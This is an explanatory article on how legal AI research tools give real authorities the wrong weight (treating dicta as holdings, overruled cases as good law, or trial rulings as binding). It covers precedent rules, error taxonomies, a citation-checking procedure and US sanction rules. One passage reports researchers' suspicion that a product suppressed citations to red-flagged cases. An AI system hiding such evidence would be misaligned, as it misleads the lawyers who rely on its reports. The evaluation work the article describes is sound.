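# Doctrinal misweighting in legal AI: real authorities given the wrong weight

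## What gives a legal authority its weight

Lawyers support a claim about the law by citing an authority, such as a case, statute or regulation. Research products built on large language models now cite authorities too, and their best-known failure is citing a case that no court ever decided. Another failure is harder to see. An answer can cite a real case and describe it correctly but still get the law wrong, because it treats a side remark as a ruling, an overruled decision as good law, or one trial judge's opinion as equal to a higher court's.

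Giving a real authority the wrong weight can be called "doctrinal misweighting" or "weighting error," though neither is an established term among lawyers or computer scientists. Most published figures on legal AI count these errors together with misdescriptions of real cases, so the two need to be kept distinct. Identifying a wrong weight requires knowing the right one, and the American rules that determine it take some explaining.

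### The ladder of courts

In a common law country such as the United States, past judicial decisions are themselves a source of law. A court must follow some of them, called binding authority. It may consider the others, called persuasive authority, but need not follow them. In *Hart v. Massanari*, an opinion for the federal appeals court that covers the western states, Kozinski (2001) explained that a judge can weigh persuasive authority carefully and still decide differently, but must follow binding authority even if the judge thinks the rule unwise.

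Whether a decision binds a court depends first on the rank and territory of the court that issued it. *Which Court Is Binding?* (Wayne, 2025), a handout from Georgetown University's law school, describes the federal court hierarchy. At the bottom are 94 district courts, which hold trials. Above them are 12 regional courts of appeals, each covering an area called a circuit, and a specialized one that hears patent and trademark appeals. The Supreme Court is at the top. A court's decisions bind the courts below it, but only within its territory. For example, a federal trial judge in Ohio must follow the Sixth Circuit's decisions, but may consider those of the Fourth Circuit, which covers North Carolina, without having to follow them.

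The courts of appeals have an internal hierarchy. A panel of three judges decides most appeals, and the full court occasionally rehears a case "en banc". When a panel first settles a question in a precedential opinion, its answer binds the trial courts below and every later panel until the en banc court or the Supreme Court decides otherwise. Mead (2012), in *Stare Decisis in the Inferior Courts*, calls this "law of the circuit" a particularly rigid form of precedent.

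At the other extreme, a federal trial judge's decision binds no other judge, and does not even bind the same judge in another case, according to a standard treatise that the Supreme Court (2011) quoted in *Camreta v. Greene*. Prosecutors in Kansas relied on a single 2007 ruling by a federal trial judge to defend a cell-phone search. The Kansas courts cited *Camreta* and said this ruling was not the binding precedent the prosecutors needed.

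Each state has its own court hierarchy, which is separate from the federal hierarchy rather than below it. A state's highest court has the final say on that state's law, so a federal judge applying Ohio contract law must follow the Ohio Supreme Court's interpretation of it. The US Supreme Court has the final say on federal law, whether the question comes from a state or federal court. Federal trial and appeals courts do not bind state courts at all. A court's name is not a reliable guide to its rank, since the Court of Appeals is an intermediate court in Virginia but the highest court in New York.

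Constitutions and statutes outrank case law, but courts interpret them, and a court's interpretation of a statute binds like any other ruling. Treatises and law review articles are never binding.

### Which words in an opinion count

The holding is the ruling a court needed to make to decide the case, and a dictum (plural dicta) is a statement it did not need to make. Suppose a court rules that a cyclist who ran a red light must pay for the damage, and adds that a pedestrian would have to pay as well. The ruling on the cyclist is the holding, while the remark about pedestrians is a dictum, so a later court deciding a pedestrian's case may disagree with it.

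In *Stare Decisis*, a lecture to federal appellate judges, Re (1975) explained why dicta do not bind by citing Chief Justice John Marshall, who wrote in 1821 that a court investigates the question before it with care but seldom works out how its general remarks would affect other cases. Dicta can still persuade. Re thought their persuasive force depends on how relevant and reasonable the remark is and how much respect its author commands. In *Ashcroft v. al-Kidd* (2011), the Supreme Court faulted an appeals court for relying, among other things, on a footnote in a trial court's opinion, which was weak authority both because it was dictum and because it came from a trial court.

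The line between binding and non-binding statements is less sharp than the definitions suggest. *The Adjudicative Model of Precedent* (2023) notes that most jurisdictions ask whether a statement was "necessary" to the outcome, and that the meaning of "necessary" is highly contestable. Careful lawyers can therefore disagree about whether a given paragraph is binding, which limits how precisely anyone can grade a legal AI on this distinction.

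An opinion's weight also depends on how many judges join it. If more than half do, it is a majority opinion and its holding makes precedent. On the Supreme Court, that takes five of the nine justices. Sometimes more than half agree on who wins but not on why, and the leading opinion is then only a plurality. In *Bartlett v. Strickland* (2009), a voting rights case, three justices joined the lead opinion and two more supported the result on other grounds. Lower courts must then look for the narrowest ground that supports the result, under a rule from *Marks v. United States* (1977) that is notoriously hard to apply. A dissent explains why the outvoted judges disagree and binds nobody, but a later court may adopt its reasoning. In *Girouard v. United States* (1946), the Supreme Court adopted much the same reasoning that dissenters had put forward in 1931.

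Appeals courts also designate most of their decisions "unpublished", which means that they do not count as precedent. Kozinski reported that around 2000, only about 16 percent of decided cases in the Ninth Circuit ended in a published disposition, compared with a national average of 20 percent. He likened an unpublished disposition to a letter from the court to parties who already know the facts. Despite the name, the full texts are available on Westlaw and Lexis, the two big commercial databases. *Hart* arose because a lawyer had cited an unpublished disposition, *Rice v. Chater*, against the court's rules. A later federal rule lets lawyers cite unpublished opinions issued since 2007 but does not require any court to treat them as binding.

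The weight of the Supreme Court's interim orders, which it issues on urgent requests while a case is pending, is less settled. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The "Interim Docket" or "Shadow Docket"* (2026), lower courts must follow these orders to the extent that they indicate how a legal question is likely to be decided. The Court issues many of them without giving reasons, so a lower court may have to guess how broadly an order applies.

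### How a case loses force

An opinion's weight can change over time. A higher court may reverse the decision, which changes the outcome of the case, or vacate it, which removes its binding effect without putting the opposite ruling in its place. A court can also vacate only part of a decision. In *Camreta*, the Supreme Court vacated an appeals court's ruling that a child protection worker needed a warrant to interview a suspected abuse victim at school, but left the same court's ruling on official immunity in place. Even a vacated opinion can still be persuasive, as Kozinski conceded of the decision that *Hart* rejected.

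Overruling happens when the same court or a higher one declares the old rule wrong in a later, separate case. The Court in *Girouard* overruled three precedents in one sentence. A court can also overrule one holding in an opinion and leave the others in place, so calling a case "overruled" leaves open which holdings were rejected.

A precedent can lose its weight slowly. *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) barred the president from dismissing the heads of independent federal agencies at will. The Supreme Court narrowed it during Donald Trump's first term and overruled it in June 2026, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The majority wrote, "If anything more is left of Humphrey's, the Court overrules it." Before that, the ABA Journal reported, a trial judge had relied on *Humphrey's* to reinstate a dismissed member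 of the Federal Trade Commission, and an appeals court had upheld the decision. Lower courts must follow a Supreme Court precedent until the Supreme Court overrules it. Calling *Humphrey's* good law was therefore defensible in a 2025 brief but is a weighting error in one from July 2026.

Legislatures can end a rule too. In *Ledbetter v. Goodyear* (2007), the Supreme Court read the time limit for pay discrimination claims strictly, and in 2009 Congress amended the statute. Lawyers call such a case superseded by statute. No court overruled *Ledbetter*, so someone who looks only for later cases that reject it may find nothing wrong.

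Milder treatments leave the precedent in force. A court limits a case by confining it to facts like the original ones. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) describes two other treatments. A court distinguishes a case by showing that it does not apply because the facts or the stage of the litigation differ, and criticizes a case by questioning its reasoning without necessarily overruling it. A distinguished case may keep its full weight in disputes that do resemble it.

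Tracking all this by hand would be impractical, so lawyers use a citator, a service that records how later decisions treated a case. The main American ones are Shepard's, on Lexis, and KeyCite, on Westlaw. Each lists the later decisions that cite a case, labels their treatment of it ("overruled by", "distinguished by") and attaches a warning symbol. A red flag in KeyCite means that the case is no longer good law on at least one point, which may not be the point the lawyer cares about. Citators also make mistakes.

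### One sentence, many weights

An invented dispute under an invented federal statute shows how the rules combine. The statute requires "written notice" before a repossession. A lender emails Dana Reyes that it is about to repossess her car, and then takes it. Reyes sues in the federal trial court in Columbus, Ohio, in 2026, and the lender's lawyer finds this sentence: "An email is written notice under the Act."

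| Where the sentence appears | What it does to the judge in Columbus |
|---|---|
| Holding of a US Supreme Court majority | Binds |
| Holding of a published Sixth Circuit panel opinion | Binds |
| The same opinion, but the lender in that case had sent a paper letter | Persuades, as a dictum |
| Unpublished Sixth Circuit decision | Persuades |
| Published holding of the Ninth Circuit | Persuades, since Ohio is outside its territory |
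| Ruling by the judge in the next courtroom | Persuades |
| Ohio Supreme Court, reading the federal statute | Persuades, since that court has the last word only on Ohio law |
| Dissent in a published Sixth Circuit case | Counts for nothing as precedent if the majority held the opposite |
| Sixth Circuit holding from 2015; Congress required paper notice from 2021 | Counts for nothing, since the repossession came later |

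The weight shown in the right-hand column depends on the court hearing the case as well as on the source, whose wording stays the same. If Reyes had sued in an Ohio state court, the Sixth Circuit's holding would be only persuasive. If Reyes had sued in a federal court in California, the Ninth Circuit's holding would be binding.

Some of the rules that give a precedent its weight are regular enough to write as logic. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) defines two relations for the civil courts of England and Wales. *H* pairs each court with the courts below it, and *B* pairs each court with the courts it binds. The paper requires *H* ⊆ *B* ⊆ *H* ∪ *I*, where *I* pairs every court with itself. This means that a court binds all courts below it, may also bind itself, and binds no others. In the paper's worked example, six earlier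 cases fit the facts of a new one but support opposite outcomes. Two are excluded because county courts decided them, and a third because the UK Supreme Court later overruled it. Where precedents still conflict, the more recent decision of the higher court should prevail. A relation between courts alone can't fully describe the American system, because whether the US Supreme Court binds an Ohio court depends on whether federal or state law is at issue. The logic also takes the set of relevant cases as given, though parties often dispute which cases are relevant.

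Many countries, including most of continental Europe, rank codes above cases. Linna and Linna (2025) explain in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* that these civil law systems have no formal rule of binding precedent, but that a consistent line of decisions from superior courts is highly persuasive. Wayne therefore overstates the difference in writing that civil law countries decide each case without regard to earlier ones. Mistakes of weight in these countries more often involve the ranking of written norms. Constitutions and treaties rank above ordinary statutes, statutes rank above decrees, and a special law, such as one on consumers, takes priority over a general one.

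### Wrong weight, wrong content, no source

Many AI research products for lawyers use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Engineers split a library of cases and statutes into passages and index them, commonly by turning each passage into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When a lawyer types a question, the system converts it in the same way, fetches the passages that match best, often with a keyword search alongside, and gives them to a language model with an instruction to answer from them and cite them. A close match in meaning doesn't show how much legal weight a passage carries. In the Reyes dispute, for example, every source in the table contains the same sentence.

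A citation in a legal AI's answer can fail in three ways. Fabrication means the authority does not exist, as with the cases ChatGPT invented in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), for which a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers. In a misrepresentation, the authority is real but does not state or decide what the answer attributes to it. Verma gives the example of a court filing that cites a real case, *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, with the correct pinpoint (the page offered in support), but quotes words that appear nowhere in the opinion. In a weighting error, the authority is real and contains what the answer attributes to it, but the answer gets its force, scope or rank wrong.

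Researchers draw these lines in different places. Verma's scheme has only two kinds of failure, fabrication and misrepresentation, and tests whether the cited source supports the claim, so an overruled case that supports the claim word for word would pass. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) comes closer to the distinction that matters here. It separates existence and attribution from "authority status", the error of presenting a dictum, a dissent or a trial ruling as controlling law, and lists wrong jurisdiction and outdated law as further categories, which are also matters of weight. *LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents on Chinese law, also lists invented sources, misapplied real sources and confusion of rank separately, though "misapplied" is broad enough to include some errors of scope.

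When an error concerns a rule's scope, it can be hard to tell whether it is a weighting error. Taranukhin and Shwartz imagine someone who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether the deadline for appeal is 30 days. An answer that says yes and cites Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A) relies on a real rule that does set a 30-day deadline. But the next subparagraph gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. This is a weighting error because the answer describes the rule correctly but applies it to a case it does not govern.

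The verb "held" causes similar trouble. An answer that reads "the court held that an email is written notice", when the court only mentioned this in passing, is strictly speaking false about what the court decided. It is more useful, though, to check whether the proposition appears in the opinion. The mistake is one of weight if the proposition is there and only its force is wrong, but the answer has misrepresented the case if the proposition appears nowhere in the opinion.

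## Checking one AI-written citation, step by step

A lawyer can check a citation for these failures by asking a series of questions, ordered to save work. A database search shows whether the case exists, and if it doesn't, the lawyer can stop there. Deciding whether a real case covers the client's situation takes reading and judgment, so that question comes later.

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson point out in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that a database lookup exposes an invented case or a mismatched case name, but catching a wrong page number, an altered quotation or a misdescribed case requires the text of the opinion. Checking whether an authority was given the right weight often requires looking beyond that text. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) graded answers from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters research products and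 found that the reason for an error often lay outside the cited document, such as when a later case had superseded it or when it did not control the question.

Timings in minutes are hard to find, but a test by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) in *Who Checks the Citations?* gives a rough indication of the effort. They ran an AI agent on excerpts from legal briefs, each containing about three and a half citations. Using GPT-5, the agent took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt to look for invented, mismatched, misquoted and misdescribed cases. Checking the cases' weight as well would have added to the work.

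### The eight questions

Most of the examples below come from Magesh and colleagues, who ran their queries in spring 2024. LexisNexis has since released a new version of its product, so the examples show what to look for rather than how the products perform today.

1. Does the source exist, and is it the one named? Enter the citation's volume, series and page number in Westlaw, Lexis or CourtListener, a free database, and compare the case name, court and date. If nothing comes up in a free database, try a commercial one before concluding that the case is invented, because the free ones have gaps. Sometimes the number is real but belongs to another case. Liu and colleagues describe a 2025 filing in which a lawyer cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* with a Westlaw number that leads to *Dolberry v. Jakob*. This is the quickest of the checks.

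2. Does the cited page contain the claim? Open the opinion at the pinpoint, read the whole paragraph and compare any quotation word for word. One failure is a match on a similar-sounding term. Lexis+ AI, the LexisNexis product, described the "equity clean-up" doctrine by citing a case that discusses only the "clean hands" doctrine, an unrelated rule about parties who acted in bad faith. If the answer gives no pinpoint, the check can mean reading the entire opinion. Free databases often omit the official page numbers, so a reader without a subscription may be unable to confirm a pinpoint at all.

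3. Is the court speaking, or someone else? Judges usually summarize the facts, the parties' arguments and the ruling under appeal before giving their own view. Read back to where the passage begins, and check whether it belongs to a dissent. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, a Thomson Reuters product, credited a court with recognizing players' intellectual property in the online game *Second Life*. The passage actually described an announcement by the game's maker, who was the defendant. This check is short if the pinpoint is right.

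4. Is it holding or dictum? Find the question the court set out to answer and the outcome at the end of the opinion, then ask whether the outcome would stand if the sentence were gone. If it would, the sentence is probably dictum. The words "we hold" are a useful sign but don't settle the matter. This is one of the slower checks, since it requires following the court's reasoning from start to finish.

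5. Is it still good law on this point? Look the case up in a citator, open the decision behind any warning and find out which issue that decision rejected. For a statute, look for amendments and the dates they took effect. Do the same for every authority that the sentence relies on, including one that it mentions without a citation. A clean case takes a moment, while a flagged one means reading at least part of a second opinion.

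6. Does it bind this court? The first page of an opinion usually shows the court, the date and whether the opinion is published. Compare these with the court that will hear the client's case. AI-Assisted Research once stated that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which no state court can do. A more ordinary failure is an out-of-state or trial court ruling introduced with "courts have held". Someone who knows the hierarchy of courts can do this check almost at sight.

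7. Do the facts and conditions match? Read the facts of the case, or the whole section of the statute with its definitions and exceptions. Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters product that draws on the company's own practice guides, described the rule that admits a dying person's statement as evidence, and added that the rule could in theory apply to any case. The federal rule covers only homicide prosecutions and civil cases. How long this takes depends on how well the checker knows the client's facts.

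8. Is the claim as strong as the source, and no stronger? Compare the verbs and qualifiers. "Suggested" can turn into "held", and a ruling about one subsection can turn into a ruling about a whole statute. A claim can also be too weak, as when an answer presents a binding rule as one opinion among several. This takes little time once the checker has done the reading for the earlier questions.

Failing the first question usually means fabrication or a garbled citation, and failing the second means misrepresentation. Failing the third can mean either a weighting error, such as presenting a dissenter's view as the court's, or misrepresentation, such as attributing to the court an argument it rejected. The remaining questions mostly concern weight.

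This procedure starts from a citation, so it misses uncited statements of law, which include some of the riskiest. Magesh and colleagues often saw AI-Assisted Research state a proposition from an overruled or reversed case without citing the case. One answer described an exception to the equity clean-up doctrine with no citation. The wording appeared only in the search results listed under the answer, in a Missouri appeals court decision that the Missouri Supreme Court had overruled on that issue. The researchers suspected that the product was suppressing citations to red-flagged cases, which would hide the evidence a reader most needs. A checker should therefore find a source for any uncited statement of law before relying on it.

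### The Lapham answer, question by question

The federal Family and Medical Leave Act entitles many employees to unpaid leave and forbids employers to retaliate against them for taking it. An employee who sues for retaliation must show that the leave caused the punishment, and courts disagree about how strong the causal link must be. Under the "but-for" standard, a fired employee must prove that she would have kept her job if she had not sought leave. Under the "motivating factor" standard, she need only prove that the leave contributed to the decision to fire her.

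Lexis+ AI answered that the Eleventh Circuit "has not definitively ruled" on which standard applies. It cited *Lapham v. Walgreen Co.* as an example of courts using the but-for standard, and *Lee v. Yellowpages.com* and *Nelson v. Americold Logistics* as examples of courts using a motivating factor or similar standard. Magesh and colleagues marked the answer as a hallucination because *Lapham* was the most recent controlling case and the other two were older lower-court rulings.

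All three citations can be looked up. *Lapham*, 88 F.4th 879, is the Eleventh Circuit's decision in *Doris Lapham v. Walgreen Co*, issued on December 13, 2023. The citations for *Lee* and *Nelson* include the abbreviation "U.S. Dist.", which identifies federal trial courts, and the years 2019 and 2020. A checker can therefore see, before opening any opinion, that the answer sets two trial court rulings against a later appeals court decision.

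The answer, as Magesh and colleagues reproduce it, cites no specific page of *Lapham*, and the opinion is 34 pages long. A summary is faster to check, though it can't replace the opinion. According to Justia's *Lapham v. Walgreen Co* (2023), the court held that but-for causation is the proper standard for retaliation claims under both the federal leave act and a Florida whistleblower statute. The answer therefore accurately linked *Lapham* to the but-for standard.

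A careless search of the same opinion could produce the opposite result. Doris Lapham, who had sought leave to care for her disabled son, argued for the motivating factor standard, so the opinion discusses that standard too. National Law Review's *Eleventh Circuit Ruling on Causation Standard a Win for Employers* recounts that the court started from the text of the statute and rejected her argument. A passage describing her position would be on topic but would not state the court's view.

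The choice of standard was also part of the holding. The trial court had ruled for Walgreens without a trial, and Lapham's appeal relied on the argument that she needed to show only a contributing cause. The appeals court applied the stricter test. According to Fisher Phillips' *Court Decision Raises FMLA Retaliation Standard*, her claim failed because she could not rebut evidence that Walgreens would have fired her anyway for insubordination and dishonesty.

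*Lapham* was a few months old and still controlling when Magesh and colleagues ran the query. But a citator that looks for explicit treatment might show no warning for *Lee* or *Nelson*, because an appeals court can settle a question without mentioning every trial judge who answered it differently. The checker has to notice that a higher court answered the same question later.

The opinion is marked "publish," so it binds later Eleventh Circuit panels and the federal trial courts in Florida, Georgia and Alabama. *Lee* and *Nelson* do not bind any other judge. If the employee sued in an Alabama state court instead, *Lapham* would be only persuasive. The Florida Supreme Court could adopt a different standard for the Florida whistleblower statute, because that statute is state law.

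*Lapham* involved claims under the leave act for interfering with leave and for retaliating against the employee who sought it. Its ruling on causation concerned retaliation, as did the answer from Lexis+ AI. The case would be weaker support for a statement about interference claims.

Finally, the answer understates a binding decision by calling the question open in the Eleventh Circuit. Proskauer's *Eleventh Circuit Deepens Circuit Split Over Causation Standard for FMLA Retaliation Claims* reports that the panel "firmly established" the but-for standard for the circuit. The answer could accurately have called the question unsettled nationally, since other circuits use different standards. A lawyer who trusted the answer might build an employee's case around the motivating factor standard in front of a trial judge who had no power to adopt it.

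Lexis+ AI found the controlling case, *Lapham*, and described it accurately, so checking that citation alone would probably not have revealed the error. The answer gave *Lapham* too little weight relative to the two trial court rulings. This was easy to grade because the answer also included the explicit, false claim that the Eleventh Circuit had not settled the question. If Lexis+ AI had just listed the three cases and written that courts have applied both standards, every sentence could have been true and the lawyer would still have been misled.

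### Three shorter cases

The first concerns interest on money that clients leave with their lawyers. Many states pool small client deposits and give the interest to charity. In a challenge to Washington's program, AI-Assisted Research stated that the Ninth Circuit had found the practice a "per se" taking, meaning one that counts as a taking of private property whatever the circumstances. A three-judge panel had ruled that way, but a larger en banc panel then overruled it and weighed the circumstances.

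Both opinions are named *Washington Legal Foundation v. Legal Foundation of Washington* and come from the same court, so only the reporter citation and date tell them apart. If the answer referred to the panel's opinion, it made a weighting error, because it described a real ruling accurately but treated it as current law. If it referred to the en banc opinion, it misrepresented that opinion. Magesh and colleagues describe the error both ways, saying in one place that the answer credited the panel's holding instead of the en banc court's, and in another that it attributed the panel's holding to the en banc court. The checker also needs to look beyond the en banc decision, because the US Supreme Court reviewed the case in *Brown v. Legal Foundation of Washington* (2003). The Court thought the per se approach fitted its own precedents better, but held that the state owed the owners no compensation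 because they had lost nothing.

A California example shows why the citator search should cover every case in the sentence. Lexis+ AI wrote that police may search a car without a warrant for a driver's identification when the driver can't produce it. The answer described *Arturo D.*, in which a court had upheld such a search, and cited *People v. Lopez*, the case that overruled *Arturo D.* A court that overrules a precedent normally describes it first, so a text search of *Lopez* is likely to find language close to the old rule. A citator search for *Lopez* alone would not reveal the problem either, since *Lopez* is newer and controlling. The checker would have to look up *Arturo D.* or read far enough into *Lopez* to see that the court overruled it. The answer both treats *Arturo D.* as good law when it no longer is and misrepresents *Lopez* as support.

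An AI answer can also rely on an overruled case indirectly, by citing a later case that describes it. In a trial run before their main test, Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about the "undue burden" standard for abortion laws, which the US Supreme Court had adopted in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*. The answer treated the standard as current and cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that no court has overturned and that had a positive symbol in Shepard's. But the answer relied on the passage in *Reynolds* that described *Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022). Under *Dobbs*, courts ask only whether an abortion law has a rational basis.

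*Reynolds* would pass a check of existence, wording and citator status. A checker would find the error only by looking up the case from which *Reynolds* took the rule. Magesh and colleagues consider errors like this potentially more dangerous than an invented case, because they are subtler and harder to spot. The link and the positive symbol can make the answer look more reliable than it would with no citation.

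### Where published categories put these errors

UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes that a taxonomy of error types "continues to evade us", and that courts tend to separate plainly fake cases and quotations from trickier misstatements of real law. UNC Law Library also reports that Florida's Supreme Court amended the state's court rules in May 2026 to require filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". It isn't obvious whether an overruled case is "accurately cited" if it is quoted correctly from the right page.

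Three of the better-known schemes were built for different purposes. Magesh and colleagues designed theirs to grade whole answers from research products. Liu and colleagues at Princeton designed theirs to test software that checks briefs. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* labels court decisions that deal with AI-generated errors in filings. The table shows where each scheme would put a given error. Some placements are inferences from the definitions or labels, because none of the schemes was designed around weight.

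| Error | Magesh and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Charlotin |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | Hallucinated | Non-existent citation | Fabricated |
| The case name or page number is wrong | Misgrounded, if the source given does not support the claim | Case name mismatch, or incorrect pincite (pinpoint) | No separate label |
| The quotation is altered | Depends on whether the source still supports the claim | Verbatim misquote | False Quotes |
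| The case does not contain the claim | Incorrect if the claim is false, otherwise misgrounded | Content misrepresentation | Misrepresented |
| Weighting: an overruled case is given as good law | Incorrect or misgrounded, with inapplicable authority as a cause | No place | Probably Outdated Advice |
| Weighting: a repealed statute is given as current | Incorrect or misgrounded, with inapplicable authority as a cause | No place | Outdated Advice, Repealed Law |
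| Weighting: a dictum is given as a holding | Incorrect or misgrounded | Arguably content misrepresentation | Misrepresented, if labeled at all |
| Weighting: another circuit's ruling is given as binding | Incorrect or misgrounded, with inapplicable authority as a cause | No place | No separate label |
| Weighting: a binding ruling is given as one view among several | Incorrect, as with *Lapham* | No place | No separate label |

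Magesh and colleagues come closest to catching errors of weight, but their labels don't separate these from other errors. They call an answer incorrect if it contains any false information. They then check the sources of the remaining answers, and call an answer misgrounded if it misinterprets a source or cites an inapplicable one. They count both kinds of answer as hallucinations. The label "misgrounded" covers misrepresentations, such as citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, for the right to same-sex marriage. It also covers weighting errors, such as supporting a correct statement with an overruled case.

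"Inapplicable authority" is a narrower category, but the researchers used it to label a cause of hallucinated answers, not to grade them. It covers sources that come from the wrong jurisdiction or court, concern the wrong statute, or have been overruled. That list leaves out dicta and dissents, and the category includes some sources unrelated to the question. For example, Lexis+ AI answered a question about bankruptcy deadlines with a case about deadlines in the tax court. One answer can also have several causes, so even this category doesn't give an exact count of weighting errors.

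The Princeton scheme's five tests barely cover weight. An overruled case with the right name, page and quotation, cited for exactly what it decided, passes all five. So does a California ruling offered as binding in Ohio. It is less clear whether a dictum passes. The paper defines content misrepresentation as citing a real case that does not support the proposition, and a dictum does support it to some degree. In their blog post, Liu and colleagues instead describe citing a case for a proposition it "does not stand for". Lawyers rarely say that a case stands for its dicta, so more dicta would fail under this wording. The researchers did not build their test around dicta, though. They made some of its misrepresentations by changing the meaning of a holding, and took others from an earlier set of holdings written by language models.

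Charlotin's "Outdated Advice" is the only top-level label in the three schemes that describes a weighting error and nothing else. For example, in the entry for *Lewis v. Eagle County Government*, a Colorado case from November 2025, Charlotin recorded four fabricated cases, four misrepresented ones and one repealed law in one lawyer's filing. But the labels describe what a court found, and a judge who has already found four invented cases has little reason to work out whether a fifth, real case was cited for dictum.

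### When lawyers disagree about the answer

*Lapham* also raises a harder problem. Suppose a manager in Georgia emails an employee, "I'm firing you because you took leave." The employee sues in federal court, and a research tool tells her lawyer that under *Lapham* she must prove but-for causation. It isn't clear that the tool has made an error.

Doris Lapham had no such email. Courts often use the three-stage *McDonnell Douglas* framework for cases built on indirect evidence. The employee first presents enough evidence to suggest retaliation, the employer then gives a legitimate reason for the dismissal, and the employee must then show that this reason is a pretext. Lapham's appeal was about what she had to prove within that framework. Seyfarth's *Eleventh Circuit Holds FMLA Retaliation Requires But For Showing* describes the ruling as covering claims "addressed within the burden-shifting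 framework". On this reading, the court did not need to decide how to treat cases with direct evidence, so anything it wrote about them is dictum, and the tool has stretched the holding beyond its scope.

Justia's summary gives the standard for retaliation claims without that limit, and there is a good argument for the broader reading. The court relied on the wording of the statute, which is the same whether the evidence is an email or suspicious timing. A lawyer who takes this view would mark the tool's answer as correct. The disagreement is about how much of the court's reasoning was "necessary" to the result, which is the contestable part of the definition of a holding.

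Grading the answer only as "right" or "wrong" would hide this disagreement. Asking whether the answer discloses the limit would be more informative. The tool could have written that *Lapham* adopted the but-for standard in a case based on indirect evidence, and that the court's reading of the statute probably extends to direct evidence too. Lawyers on both sides could accept that statement, and the employee's lawyer would see from it that the standard for direct evidence is open to argument.

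Other disagreements concern what a citation is for. Magesh and colleagues graded citations to overruled cases as misgrounded, though they acknowledge that such a case can help a lawyer starting research on a question because it may lead to the decisions that replaced it. Their grading is reasonable when the answer cites the case to support a statement of current law. If the answer describes the case as overruled and cites it to explain how the law developed, the citation is sound.

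## What courts do when the cited case is real but misused

A bad citation in a research answer does no damage in court until a lawyer signs a brief that repeats it. Signing the brief subjects the lawyer to duties to the judge, most of them decades older than language models. Judges have punished lawyers under these duties for misquoting or misdescribing real cases. They rarely punish a lawyer for giving a correctly described case too much weight, partly because arguing about the weight of precedents is a large part of a lawyer's job.

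### What a lawyer's signature promises

In civil cases in the federal trial courts, the main rule is Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A lawyer who signs a brief certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law supports its legal contentions or that there is a nonfrivolous argument for changing the law. A lawyer who makes a sincere mistake can still violate the rule if a reasonable inquiry would have exposed it. An opponent who wants sanctions must first give the lawyer 21 days to withdraw or correct the brief. A judge can also act unprompted, by ordering the lawyer to "show cause", or explain why no sanction should follow.

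The Rule 11 certificate covers a brief's legal contentions, not its citations. Suppose a brief states a rule correctly but cites an overruled case for it, and a newer case supports the same rule. Existing law still supports the contention, so Rule 11 probably doesn't cover the mistake. Federal courts can instead use their inherent authority to punish abuse of the judicial process, and appeals courts have a separate rule against frivolous appeals.

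States license lawyers and set their ethical duties, mostly by adopting versions of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct. Rule 1.1 requires competence, including thoroughness and preparation, and a comment to the rule extends this to keeping up with relevant technology. A lawyer who relies on a repealed statute because she did not check it may breach Rule 1.1 even if she believed what she wrote.

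Rule 3.3, on candor, bars a lawyer from knowingly making a false statement of law to a court and requires her to correct one she has already made. She must also disclose any authority from the controlling jurisdiction that she knows to be directly adverse to her client's position, if her opponent has not. This disclosure duty is the closest the Model Rules come to regulating weight, because a lawyer can't comply without working out which authorities control. Suppose a lawyer in a retaliation case before a federal judge in Georgia wants the easier "motivating factor" standard. She would have to mention *Lapham*, the Eleventh Circuit decision that rejected it, if the employer's lawyer had not. She could still argue that *Lapham* was wrong or does not cover her client's facts.

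Both parts of Rule 3.3 require actual knowledge, though a disciplinary body may infer it from the circumstances. A lawyer who trusted a research tool's statement that the Eleventh Circuit had not ruled might therefore breach Rule 1.1 without breaching Rule 3.3. In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), on generative AI, the bar association advises lawyers to check AI output before filing it and to correct misleading arguments and missing controlling authority. The opinion is advisory, but it treats some errors of weight as the lawyer's responsibility.

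### Weak arguments and misleading ones

*Golden Eagle Distributing v. Burroughs*, decided by the Ninth Circuit in 1986, is the leading case on how far Rule 11 restricts legal argument. The suit, over an allegedly defective computer system, had moved from Minnesota to California. Burroughs's lawyers argued that California's time limit for suing applied. Their argument required extending existing law, but their brief presented it as already established. They also left out contrary decisions on another point. The trial judge sanctioned them for both.

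The Ninth Circuit reversed, holding that Rule 11 does not require lawyers to label which of their arguments would extend the law, and does not punish them merely for omitting adverse cases. Otherwise a lawyer would have to search for her opponent's authorities and then decide, as a judge would, whether each was contrary or could be distinguished. Five judges, including Kozinski, who later wrote *Hart*, dissented from the decision not to rehear the case. When the federal rulemakers revised Rule 11 in 1993, they did not require lawyers to identify arguments for changing the law, but said judges should be more tolerant of those who do.

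Other courts have been stricter about omissions. In *Jorgenson v. County of Volusia* (1988), the Eleventh Circuit upheld Rule 11 sanctions against lawyers who had asked for an emergency order without citing controlling decisions against their position.

*Precision Specialty Metals v. United States* (2003) shows that a lawyer can mislead a court with real quotations from real sources. A judge of the Court of International Trade had ordered a government lawyer to file a response "forthwith". She filed it days later and defended the delay by quoting authorities that defined the word loosely. She cut from her quotations a reference to a Supreme Court statement that "forthwith" usually means within 24 hours in matters of court procedure. The Federal Circuit upheld a formal reprimand under the trade court's version of Rule 11 because her editing gave a misleading impression of the state of the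 law. This is close to a sanction for a weighting error, since she had made weaker authority look decisive by hiding a statement from a higher court.

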